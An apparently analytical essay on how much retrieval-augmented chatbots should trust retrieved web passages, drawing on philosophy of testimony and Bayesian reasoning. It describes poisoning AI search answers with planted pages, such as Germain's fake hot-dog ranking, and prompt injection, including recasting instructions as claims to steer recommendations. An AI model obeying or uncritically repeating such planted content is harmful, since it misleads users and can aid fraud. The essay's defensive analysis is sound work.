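# How Much a Language Model Should Trust the Testimony It Retrieves

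## Retrieved claims as testimony

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that answers questions using documents it fetches at the time, from the web or from a fixed collection. Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are familiar examples. Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its training and about subjects too obscure for it to have learned in training. It also gives the model claims from authors it cannot question, some of whom write to deceive it. How much it should believe them is a question about testimony, which philosophers and courts worked on long before engineers did.

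In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent twenty minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. "Every word is a lie," he wrote afterwards, in an account that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted at length in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Germain claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He gave his winning total as 7.5 hot dogs, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The other reporters he listed were a mix of invented ones and real ones who had given him permission. Less than 24 hours later, Google was repeating the ranking in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. ChatGPT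 also repeated it, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not.

Claude's result is ambiguous, and Gizmodo acknowledged that Claude was either more discerning or slower to catch on. A test that checks only answers can't distinguish a model that read the page and discounted it, which shows some judgement, from one that was lucky because its search never returned the page.

The same weakness has more harmful uses. Germain found AI answers repeating a cannabis-gummy brand's claim that its products are "free from side effects". *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, September 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with help from AI Overviews that presented him as a professional football player.

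### How a passage reaches the model

Germain's day-old page did not need to be in any model's training data, although Schneier's title refers to training data. As Futurism explained, the trick exploits the searches chatbots run when they cannot answer from their training.

Typically, a user types a question, and the model, or the software around it, decides whether to look anything up. In the search tool that OpenAI recommends to developers, the model decides based on the content of the prompt. If a search is needed, the question is turned into search queries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, a help page, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then review the results and send a narrower query. Google calls its version of this process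 query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds can trigger parallel searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

A search engine matches each query against its index of pages and ranks the results. Software then copies pieces of text, called passages, from the high-ranking pages into the model's input, alongside the user's question. Developers who use OpenAI's tool can set how much text is included, and the more elaborate versions let the model open a page, look for a phrase in it and search again before answering. The model then writes its reply a word or so at a time, with each word depending on everything in the input, and attaches links to some of the pages. Nothing in this last step certifies that a passage is true, and the model receives it as text, much like the question.

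The search step determines which sources the model sees before the model weighs any of them. Google tells website owners that its AI features use the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. Those systems favor relevant pages with signs of quality. Such pages are true often enough for the ranking to be useful, but some are false. Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating reporters, so Germain's page had hardly any competition.

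Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider imitated Germain with a rival page that put her first, citing a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming him. Both pages were false, so accuracy can't explain why the chatbot favored his. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that his page had more standing in search, partly because other blogs had picked up the story and partly because his own BBC article repeated the claim to say it was untrue. If he is right, his public retraction helped keep the chatbot repeating the false claim.

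### Can a web page testify, and can a model be a hearer?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a claim that someone offers as true and that a hearer accepts without having checked it directly. Directions from a stranger are testimony, and so is a textbook. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of scientists, journalists and other people who know more.

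Testimony comes from people and organisations, and a web page only carries it. It helps to distinguish the source, meaning the person or organisation whose testimony a passage carries, from the website that hosts it. For the hot-dog ranking the two are nearly the same, since Germain wrote the article and owned the site. On a discussion forum they are entirely different, because one company hosts the words of millions of strangers.

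With some text, it is hard to find anyone who offers the claim as true. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* traces one odd item in Gemini's answers to a magazine piece in which the singer Ariana Grande reportedly teased Lady Gaga about being two days older than her. Grande was joking and not trying to inform anyone. Machine-written text is harder to classify, and it is no longer rare. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. An outlet that publishes such an article under its own name still presents it as true, and readers are entitled to hold the outlet to it. That seems enough to count the article as testimony, even if no person drafted it. When no publisher stands behind a passage, it is more like a reading from an unfamiliar instrument, and a hearer would want to know how the instrument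 behaves before relying on it.

Whether a model can be the hearer is more contested. Taking someone's word ordinarily means coming to believe what they say, and some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs as humans do. Marchal and colleagues report this dispute but decline to settle it. They hold that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people. They also point to a family of theories on which a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, if it reliably tracks the truth.

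*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how six models judge informants in a fictional river village. Each prompt showed a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two informants, one of whom had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated their credence in new claims from 0 to 100. On fresh river forecasts, all six gave more credence to the informant with the better record, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of the six also gave that informant more credence on hidden natural causes, such as the cause of a summer fever, but almost no extra credence on spirits. Those five models responded to both the speaker and the subject, as a hearer would. However, their task was easier than judging web pages, because the prompt contained each informant's complete and correct record, which web pages seldom provide.

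A second line of work measures how strongly a model believes a claim. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's degree of belief as its confidence in an answer, expressed as a probability, and tests whether that confidence changes with the evidence as Bayesian theory says it should. Confidence followed the theory only partly. Confidence and accuracy were high when the models received true and relevant evidence, but responses to conflicting evidence were inconsistent. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, although under Bayesian theory it should have had no effect.

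None of this shows that a model believes things in the full sense, but a norm of uptake (a rule for when and how far to accept a report) does not require belief. Any system that receives passages and produces answers has some pattern in how the passages affect the answers. Its builders shape that pattern through training, filters and written guidance, whether or not they think of it as a policy on trust. Ignoring every passage would also be a policy. Some patterns are better than others because they give users a larger share of true answers, so it makes sense to ask which to build.

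One could object that the result is an engineering tolerance rather than a norm of belief. The objection has some merit, because parts of the human practice of testimony concern what people owe each other, as when a speaker resents being doubted without cause, and it is unclear that a model could owe a web author anything. Philosophers disagree about how large that part is. The part about evidence, such as how much more likely a report of this kind from this source makes its claim, carries over easily. To say that a model believes a claim can then mean that it answers and acts as though the claim were true, with whatever confidence its behaviour shows. Its trained-in belief is what it would answer without any retrieved text.

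### Claims and instructions

A retrieved page can also contain instructions for any AI assistant that reads it, such as to recommend a certain product or forward the user's email. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Whether the model should obey depends on whether the page has the authority to instruct it.

Developers are fairly clear that retrieved text has little authority to instruct a model. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks sources of instructions. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the 2024 version puts the platform's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool outputs last. By default, the model must assume that tool outputs and quoted text contain untrusted data, and treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it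 wants its model to act. Web page authors are not among the "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The principals are chiefly Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users.

Such rules do almost nothing to settle whether a model should believe a passage it has classed as information. As far as anyone has described it, Germain's article contained no instructions, so a model that ranked every instruction correctly could still have named him champion. Credibility also doesn't depend on authority. A user with authority over the assistant may be quite wrong about the boiling point of ethanol, and a medical journal deserves a great deal of belief even though it has no authority over the assistant.

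The distinction between instructions and claims gives less protection than one might hope, because a manipulator can often rewrite an instruction as a claim. A well-trained model will disregard a retrieved instruction such as "Recommend this clinic." But if the user has asked for the best clinic in Turkey and the model believes a retrieved claim that "This clinic has the best results in Turkey," it will recommend the clinic while still following the user's instructions. The published guidance is less detailed on how to handle claims. Anthropic lists how to weigh search results of differing reliability among the subjects on which it might give Claude more specific guidelines, but the constitution does not supply them. How far a model should trust retrieved claims remains an open question even when a developer has trained it to reliably ignore retrieved instructions.

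### Three decisions about a passage

Believing a retrieved claim involves at least three decisions. Different parts of a system may make these decisions, and each can go wrong separately.

The first decision is whether to count a passage at all. People make much of it in advance. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to up to 100 named domains, or block up to 100. Its sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses as spam, as Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported in May 2026. Sites that break the policy may rank lower in search results or not appear at all.

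Admission rules are easy to apply but coarse. Domain filters select pages by host, but the source is what matters. In June 2026 the AI search of DuckDuckGo, a privacy-minded search engine, reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed the error partly to sources being combined badly and partly to members of a Reddit forum who set out to feed falsehoods to AI models. Blocking Reddit would have excluded those posts, but also every honest first-hand report on the site. It would not have stopped Germain, who used his own domain.

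Once a passage gets in, the system must decide how far it should move the answer away from the model's trained-in belief or from what other passages say. Germain inadvertently tested this. Some chatbots had remarked that his article might be a joke, so he added the words "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. The added sentence should have carried almost no weight, since a liar can write it as easily as an honest author can. The test was informal, but it illustrates two requirements for any rule for weighing reports. The system must be able to apply the rule using what it can observe, and the rule must keep working once the people who write web pages know about it. A rule of trusting pages that deny being jokes would be easy to apply, but it would stop working as soon as those people learned of it.

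The last decision is whether and how to assert the claim to the user. After Germain's story spread, systems gave quite different answers based on the same material. Gemini cited his article and called it a lighthearted, satirical report designed to test AI search, according to eDiscovery Today. When Gizmodo tried AI Overviews, the summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions, and only when pressed for real data did it say that Germain's title rested on a single misleading or humorous source. A system can evidently let a passage into its context, give its claim almost no credence, and still tell the user something true and useful about it.

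After weighing a retrieved claim, the model must decide whether to assert it. Anthropic asks that Claude sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, so this decision depends on the weighing. Attributing the claim to its source does less than it should to let the user judge it. In the Scientific American interview, Germain said that people no longer click on links as they used to, and that for some kinds of search the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70 percent since AI Overviews appeared. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which citations raised users' trust even when the experimenters had generated them at random. OpenAI notes that its search tool often consults more sources than it cites, so even a user who checks every citation may miss the page that changed the answer.

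## Whether a report deserves belief by default

Most retrieved passages come with little more than a web address, a title and perhaps a date and a name. Often the model has no particular reason to trust or doubt the passage. Philosophers have argued about this situation since the eighteenth century, usually with a stranger in place of the web page. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a traveller newly arrived in a country who asks someone on the street for directions and is told that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Under a rule of default trust, the traveller may believe this unless there is a reason not to. Opponents think the traveller needs some positive reason to consider the stranger reliable, though they disagree about how strong it must be.

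Those who require positive reasons for believing testimony are usually reductionists, who hold that the justification for believing it comes entirely from perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers whether similar reports were true, and infers that this one is probably true. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony is a basic source of justification, like eyesight.

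### Hume's observed record

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume traced our confidence in testimony to "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how usually the facts match the reports. Experience has taught us that people have fairly good memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught in a falsehood. Hume thought that if we hadn't learned this, we wouldn't trust testimony at all. Our trust therefore varies with the circumstances, and he weighed reports of miracles the same way. His grounds for suspicion, which also apply to websites, include witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or affirm it too forcefully.

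The usual objection to Hume's account is that hardly anyone has the record of checked reports it requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady found several places where Hume's evidence that testimony is reliable itself came from other people. Most supposed checks of one report consist of hearing another. James Van Cleve replies that he has personally confirmed thousands of reports, from the existence of the Taj Mahal to the presence of beer in a fridge, and that the proportion of checks with good results matters more than the proportion of reports checked. This reasoning holds only if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. A hearer who finds the beer where someone said it was learns little about that person's grasp of ancient Greek history.

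### Trust without a record

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people have two matching natural dispositions, to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and to believe what others tell them (the principle of credulity). He argued that credulity does not come from experience, because it is strongest in small children and experience restrains it. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* turns this principle into a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override as experience gives them reasons for caution. Different people learn different reasons, so they can respond differently to the same report.

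Reid's observation about children is plausible, but it explains why they believe what they are told, not whether they should. The contemporary philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines creatures from another planet dropping a notebook in front of a passer-by. It appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the creatures' friends. The passer-by has no evidence against the report, but also no idea whether these creatures write sincerely, or even whether the marks mean what they seem to mean. Lackey thinks believing the report would be irrational, though some defenders of default trust disagree.

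Coady went further than Reid and argued that testimony could not be generally false. Suppose explorers meet a community whose reports never match the facts. To learn that a word means "tree", they would need to find people using it when trees are around. If the reports had no regular connection with the facts, the explorers could not work out what any of them meant, and so would have no grounds for calling them reports. The argument draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson. O'Brien explains in *Gullible Yet Intelligible* that Davidson thought interpreting people requires assuming that they are rational and that most of what they believe is true.

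Even if Coady is right, his conclusion is about a language as a whole. Once its words have settled meanings, anyone can use them to lie as often as they like. True beliefs also do not guarantee true assertions, since a liar may know the facts.

Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), a person may accept an individual report that is presented as true and is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons against it. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) sets out the first step of Burge's argument, that an intelligible assertion is a sign that a rational being produced it. The next step relies on the source's rationality as a guide to truth. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes the result as two default entitlements, to rely on one's own understanding of the words and to rely on the rationality of their source.

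A swindler can be perfectly rational, which is a problem for the second entitlement. Batoon's *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* calls this the rational deception objection and answers it with a Kantian argument that asserting a lie is never rational. This answer might rescue Burge's theory, but learning that a liar was irrational does little to help the person he deceived.

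Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge had given up the claim that testimony can justify beliefs independently of sense experience, but had kept the Acceptance Principle as a general licence to accept reports. The licence holds because accepting reports reliably produces true beliefs "in normal conditions", which Graham takes to mean the conditions in which people acquired the ability to understand speech. A hearer who ends up among habitual liars still has the licence, as long as the hearer's faculties are working properly and nothing suggests that conditions have changed.

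### Fricker's duty to monitor

Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) calls a general right to presume speakers trustworthy "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Fricker agrees with anti-reductionists that nobody could prove the reliability of all testimony without relying on some of it. Her position, local reductionism, requires only grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular utterance. A speaker is trustworthy in this narrow sense if her utterance is sincere and she is competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it on this occasion, it would be true. Even a notorious liar can meet both conditions when she tells someone what she had for breakfast.

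Fricker argues that a hearer must stay alert enough to notice any signs of untrustworthiness, but need not investigate everyone as a security service would. An alert hearer may start by assuming that a speaker is sincere, but may assume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, or familiar objects in front of them. On anything harder, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Fricker justifies these defaults on the grounds that nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere and that normal people rarely err about everyday things, so the defaults hold only as far as those generalizations do.

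She also thought that explaining why the speaker made the assertion was a better method than counting past successes. When a reliable friend claims to have seen flying saucers, the hearer considers whether the friend is joking, has gone mad, has been tricked or is telling the truth. The best explanation determines whether the hearer should believe the claim.

Whether a report deserves belief by default depends largely on how well people can spot a liar, and psychologists have found that they are poor at it. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2009) concluded from that research that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. Trusting blindly here means accepting a report without further thought unless the hearer already has a reason to think the speaker dishonest or incompetent. Michaelian accepted a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need reasons, but denied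 that monitoring generally provides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists empirical work on the other side, so the psychology is not settled.

### Defeaters and vigilance

A defeater is a reason that removes the justification for believing a report. The traveller loses that justification after seeing the hotel in the opposite direction, which is evidence against the claim, or noticing that the stranger is sending every tourist to the same souvenir shop, which is evidence against the speaker. Fricker separates strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from facts that merely make trustworthiness an open question. The difference matters in practice because a right to trust covers most strangers if only strong evidence can remove it, but rather few if it lapses at any doubt.

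Philosophers also disagree about whether a hearer must look for defeaters (reasons to doubt a report) or only respond to those they already have. Fricker argued that a hearer who must always be alert to defeaters is in effect assessing the speaker, which leaves little of the right to presume that the speaker is trustworthy. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that anti-reductionists can require alertness too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be partly about terminology. It matters to someone building a retrieval system because looking for defeaters takes more searches and slows the answer.

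Another argument is that anyone who accepts defeaters should also demand positive reasons. It adapts Laurence BonJour's case of a person with a reliable power of clairvoyance. BonJour thought that if evidence that the power is unreliable would make the person's beliefs unjustified, then having no evidence about its reliability should too. Christopher Green pointed out in reply that in fraud law, a plaintiff who had reason to disbelieve the defendant cannot claim "justified reliance", but one who merely lacked evidence of the defendant's honesty can. However, believing strangers is easier to defend where the victims of their lies can sue them.

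In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. Some assess the source, checking whether the speaker is competent and means well by the hearer, and others assess the content, checking whether the claim fits what the hearer already believes. Checking content need not take much extra effort, because understanding a claim already brings related beliefs to mind. On this theory, people can be vigilant and still trust others, though not blindly, because believing readily is safe if they would notice when to stop.

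The two checks can conflict, as when a trusted friend says something incredible. Fricker advises estimating the speaker's trustworthiness before considering how strange the claim is, then weighing one against the other. In a retrieval system, each check can also catch falsehoods that the other misses. A system that checked only content would accept any lie that sounded ordinary, such as a false opening time for a museum, while one that checked only sources would accept anything an intruder managed to post on a respected site.

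### Giving the speaker a share of the work

Lackey's own account requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have enough positive reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational. The hearer needs much less than a full case for the speaker's reliability. Several of her examples show that neither condition is enough alone. In one, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin, who knows he is moving to Brooklyn, tells Quinn so, Quinn's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because no evidence could have stopped him from believing it. A model that adopts whatever it retrieves is in Quinn's position, and a test that used only accurate pages would never reveal this.

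In another case, a teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately from good textbooks, and her pupils learn from her. If that is right, the speaker's words must be reliable, but the speaker need not believe them. This is useful when considering machine-written pages, which may have no believer behind them. Critics say some hybrid accounts inherit the old objections or create new ones. A practical difficulty with Lackey's hybrid account is that hearers may meet every requirement that applies to them and still be unable to tell whether the speaker has met the rest.

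On Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman's assurance view, someone who tells a friend that the ice-cream shop is open gives her word as well as producing evidence, and the friend's reason for belief comes from that assurance. Hinchman defines telling by the speaker's intentions: she intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe the claim, to recognise that intention, and to gain the reason directly through recognising it. Assurance has to be intentional, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if someone left it by accident.

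Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears the remark about the ice-cream shop. Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the friend does and is equally good at judging testimony. The speaker assured only the friend, yet Evelyn's belief seems just as well justified. The assurance may affect what the speaker and the friend owe each other, but it is hard to see how it gives the friend more reason to think the shop is open.

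### What changes on the open web

These accounts were mostly built around people talking to one another, and some of their premises hold less well on the open web. Because anyone can publish there, many pages come from sources with no track record that a model could check, and Hume's account relies on such a record. Fricker's presumption of competence covers everyday matters, such as what someone had for breakfast, but people more often search the web for specialized topics like drug interactions and tax law. A model monitoring a page for signs of unreliability also lacks many of the cues available in conversation, since a page has no tone of voice and its author had time to revise it.

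Lying on the web also often carries no penalty. Hume wanted witnesses who had "a great deal to lose" if they were exposed, and who testified to public events in places where exposure was unavoidable. An anonymous author with a cheap domain has nothing comparable to lose. Hume also described Alexander, an ancient false prophet who started out in remote Paphlagonia, where nobody was equipped to refute him. Alexander's reputation eventually reached the emperor in Rome. An obscure question like the one Germain chose is the equivalent of Paphlagonia for a retrieval system.

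The most damaging difference is that people can write text in order to have it retrieved. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the pages relevant to a question are deceptive, and that a deceptive page is *k* times as likely as an honest one to reach the model, because its author designed it to match the question. The deceptive share of what the model reads is then

*fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*).

Suppose one page in a thousand is deceptive. If deceptive pages are as likely as honest ones to be retrieved for a question, 0.1% of the passages the model retrieves will be deceptive. If they are 100 times as likely to be retrieved, the share is about 9%, and if they are 1,000 times as likely, it is 50%. Reid and Coady could therefore be right about how honest people are in general, and a model that trusted by default could still take half its passages on that question from liars. Fricker states the relevant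 principle, that if a significant share of a class lacks some property, nobody should infer that a member has it merely because it belongs to the class.

Burge's licence would still cover a system deceived in this way, provided the system had no reason to think conditions were abnormal, but that does not help a user who has paid a fraudulent clinic. Builders do have such a reason, since they know that people write pages to manipulate AI answers. That knowledge cancels the presumption in favour of any passage from the open web, even though it does not show that the particular page is false. Intelligibility has also become weaker evidence of a rational source, now that software can produce any number of fluent pages making claims that nobody has an opinion about.

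On the assurance view, a speaker gives the people they address a reason to believe them that an eavesdropper doesn't get. A model reading the web is mostly an eavesdropper, because most web authors write for human readers. The authors most likely to address a model are those trying to influence its answers, so being addressed is a poor reason for it to trust a page.

### Default trust in a closed store

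Michaelian points out that the same way of forming beliefs can be gullible in one environment and sensible in another. A hospital might give a model a store of its own treatment guidelines. Only named clinicians can add to it, a clinician who forged an entry could lose their career, and nobody writes entries to outrank a competitor's. The store has all the features that the open web lacks, and default trust works well there. A reductionist would say that the curators' checks are the positive reason to trust the entries, and that the builders hold this reason on the model's behalf. Someone who accepts Burge's principle would say that conditions are normal. The model should behave the same way on either view.

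This trust extends only to subjects the curators know, so a remark about the hospital's legal liability in a dosing guideline deserves no special credit. Entries can still be mistaken or outdated, and a newer guideline overrides an older one. Most importantly, the store must be closed to outsiders. Many company stores take in customer emails, support tickets or edits from a public wiki. Such passages deserve no more default trust than a web page, because trust depends on who can write to the store, regardless of who owns it.

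### Whether training can supply positive reasons

If default trust fails on the open web, the alternative is to demand a positive reason for believing each report. The traditional objection is that a hearer would then know almost nothing. Reid thought most people could not find reasons for believing a thousandth part of what others tell them. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to verify much of what her parents say, and Van Cleve accepts that children's trust therefore has only a practical justification. That answer is awkward to apply to a retrieval system, which typically searches when it lacks the knowledge it needs. If the system rejected every unsupported report, it would fail on many of the questions its builders added retrieval to answer.

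A model starts with more background than a child or a traveller, but whether that background counts depends on the kind of reductionism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Almost all of a language model's training text is testimony, and the model has never checked a report by seeing for itself, so by that standard training on text supplies very little. Fricker's standard is more generous, because she lets hearers judge a particular speaker using everything they already believe, including beliefs that testimony helped to form. By her standard, a model has reasons of the right kind if it has learned, for example, that manufacturers praise their own products or that drug regulators publish official labels.

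Tomoji Shogenji's defence of reductionism applies only imperfectly to a language model. He argues that the experience by which a child learns to interpret words also supports the credibility of the people using them, and that trust gains a little confirmation whenever an expectation based partly on testimony comes true. But in its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a falsehood that many sites repeat is as predictable as a truth. Success at prediction therefore shows mainly that reports agree with other reports.

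Later training can come closer to Hume's observation of facts. Developers can give a model questions with independently known answers, let it search, and reward correct replies, so that it learns which sources misled it. By Van Cleve's point about samples, a modest number of these checks can support trust in a large class. But the sample must resemble what the model will meet in use, and an adversary tries to prevent that. Anyone can copy a page's layout, measured tone or references. Training therefore gives better reasons for trusting a kind of source that is hard to counterfeit, such as a regulator's own website, than for trusting a page that looks like reliable ones.

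### The rules a system could follow

Each account can now be put as a rule for a claim in a retrieved passage, except where no such rule is possible.

| Account | Rule | Computability and response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Group reports by source and subject. Accept a report if its group has at least *N* checked claims and the true share exceeds a set threshold; otherwise withhold belief. | Computable where someone has checked the claims. New sources fail automatically. An adversary can build a record with true claims and then exploit it. |
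| Reid | Accept the claim unless the passage shows a warning sign from a learned list. | Easy to compute. An adversary who learns the list avoids the signs. |
| Coady | None for a single report. | The argument concerns a whole language, so it cannot sort one passage from another. |
| Burge | If outsiders cannot write to the channel, accept any intelligible assertion unless the system holds a stronger reason against it. If they can, suspend the default. | Computable if the builders know who has write access. It fails if an intruder gains that access. |
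| Fricker | Estimate *s*, the probability that the assertion is sincere, and *c*, the probability that it is true if sincere. Accept if *s* × *c* exceeds a threshold. Start *s* high, and start *c* high only for everyday subjects. | Computable as an estimate. On the open web the high starting value for *s* invites abuse. |
| Lackey | Accept if the system has some positive reason for trust and the source is in fact reliable. | A model can check for a reason. Reliability is not visible in the passage, so the operator has to audit sources separately. |
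| Moran and Hinchman | Accept if the author has given this hearer an assurance. | Not computable, because it depends on the author's intentions. Any observable substitute, such as a publisher's guarantee, is ordinary evidence. |

Burge's row adds a condition about outsiders to the Acceptance Principle, which lets a program look up whether "normal conditions" hold. In Fricker's row, *s* × *c* slightly understates the chance that the claim is true, because someone trying to lie sometimes states a truth by accident.

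For a closed store, the modified version of Burge's rule is good enough and takes little effort to apply. For the open web, Fricker's rule is the most promising if builders drop the presumption of sincerity and set *s* by her other method, which is to ask why someone would have published the claim. For Germain's article, the question is why a page on a reporter's own website would rank its owner first in a sport with no other coverage. A joke, a boast and an experiment are all better explanations than a real championship in South Dakota. Because the method does not depend on spotting a lie from its style, an adversary cannot evade it merely by writing well. It is weakest against a liar whose page gives no hint of what he stands to gain.

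## How far one report should move a belief

Asking why someone published a claim can give a model a reason to believe or doubt it, but does not say how far the report should change what the model already thinks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns such reasons into a quantity. The rule is simplest with odds. A claim with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, meaning one chance of being true for every 99 of being false. When a report of the claim arrives,

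odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

A source can be right nearly all the time and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a forecaster in a desert predicts a dry day every morning. If it rains one day in a hundred, the forecaster is right 99% of the time, but a listener learns nothing from the forecast because it is the same before wet days and dry ones. Whether a report should move a belief depends on whether the source would have said something else if the facts had been different.

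### A model of an uncertain source

The hearer usually doesn't know whether the source is reliable. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models this situation for scientific instruments, and the same mathematics fits witnesses. With probability *r* the source is reliable and asserts the claim if and only if the claim is true. Otherwise, it asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true.

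If the claim is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to make it, so its probability is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make the report, and the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*).

Suppose the probability that the source is reliable, *r*, is 0.8. If an unreliable source would make this claim one time in ten, *a* is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.82 / 0.02 = 41. The report then raises the probability of a claim that began at 1% to about 29%. If an unreliable source would be certain to make the claim, *a* is 1, the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the probability rises from 1% to only about 5%.

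The report also changes how reliable the source seems. In the first case, when the source asserts a claim that had a 1% probability, the chance that the source is reliable falls from 80% to about 29%. In the second case, it falls below 4%. A hearer who gets an unlikely claim from a fairly good source should therefore believe the claim somewhat more and trust the source considerably less.

Bovens and Hartmann acknowledge that treating sources as either perfect or useless is an idealization. The model's advantage is that it separates how likely a source is to be reliable from what the source would say if it weren't, which a single credibility score would merge.

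### Why a motive matters when the record is good

In an 1814 essay, reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how a motive to lie affects the credibility of testimony. Someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If he has no favourite among the false numbers, he would name 79 in only one lie out of 999, and the probability that 79 came up is 90%. Now suppose he has staked money on 79, so that he names it in one lie out of nine. He still lies only one time in ten, but the probability that 79 came up falls to 7.5%.

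The loss occurs because the bet lowers the likelihood ratio from about 9,000 (0.9 divided by 0.1/999) to 81 (0.9 divided by 0.1/9). The witness's overall record is the same either way, because it includes how often he lies but not which lies he prefers.

A clinic's website might list its address, opening hours and surgeons accurately, and a system that checked those facts would give the site a high *r*. But if the clinic is dishonest about anything, it will be dishonest about having the best results in the country, so *a* is close to 1 for that claim. The ratio is then about 1 / (1 − *r*), and the system would need to be about 97.6% sure that the site is reliable for the claim to carry as much weight as the ordinary report with a ratio of 41.

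A source's motive can also make its report more credible. An unreliable clinic would hardly ever admit to a high infection rate on its own site. Setting *a* at 0.01 for such an admission gives a ratio of 401. This holds only if the clinic wrote the admission. If a competitor posing as the clinic wrote it, *a* would again be close to 1.

Adversaries on the web choose both the claim and the question it is meant to answer. Germain's record as a BBC journalist would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of his hot-dog ranking, because he wrote that page to spread one particular falsehood. A single trust score for each author or domain can't account for this, so the system needs a value of *a* for the specific claim.

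### Improbable claims and Hume on miracles

Hume advised anyone judging a reported miracle to ask which would be more miraculous, the event or the falsehood of the report, and to reject the greater miracle. A report makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim. The Scottish minister George Campbell complained in 1762 that Hume's maxim, put in plain words, was a truism, and Earman agrees. *Hume, miracles, and probabilities* defends Hume by proposing a different reading of the maxim. Even a truism can be useful here, because a system that applies it has to compare two numbers when it might otherwise have looked at only one.

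Hume also held that testimony is weaker evidence the more unusual the event it reports. His contemporary Richard Price objected that people often rightly believe reports of very improbable events, such as lottery results. Laplace's example of the witness without a bet supports Price, because the witness's report raised the probability that number 79 was drawn from one in a thousand to 90%.

Laplace's second example supports Hume. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says that a white ball was drawn. White also had one chance in a thousand, but the probability that he is right is only 9/1008, less than 1%. If the lottery number was not 79, a lying witness had 999 false numbers to choose from, whereas if the ball is black, he can only lie by saying it is white. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9,000 in the lottery and 9 in the urn, so an event's improbability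 alone does not determine how strongly a report supports it.

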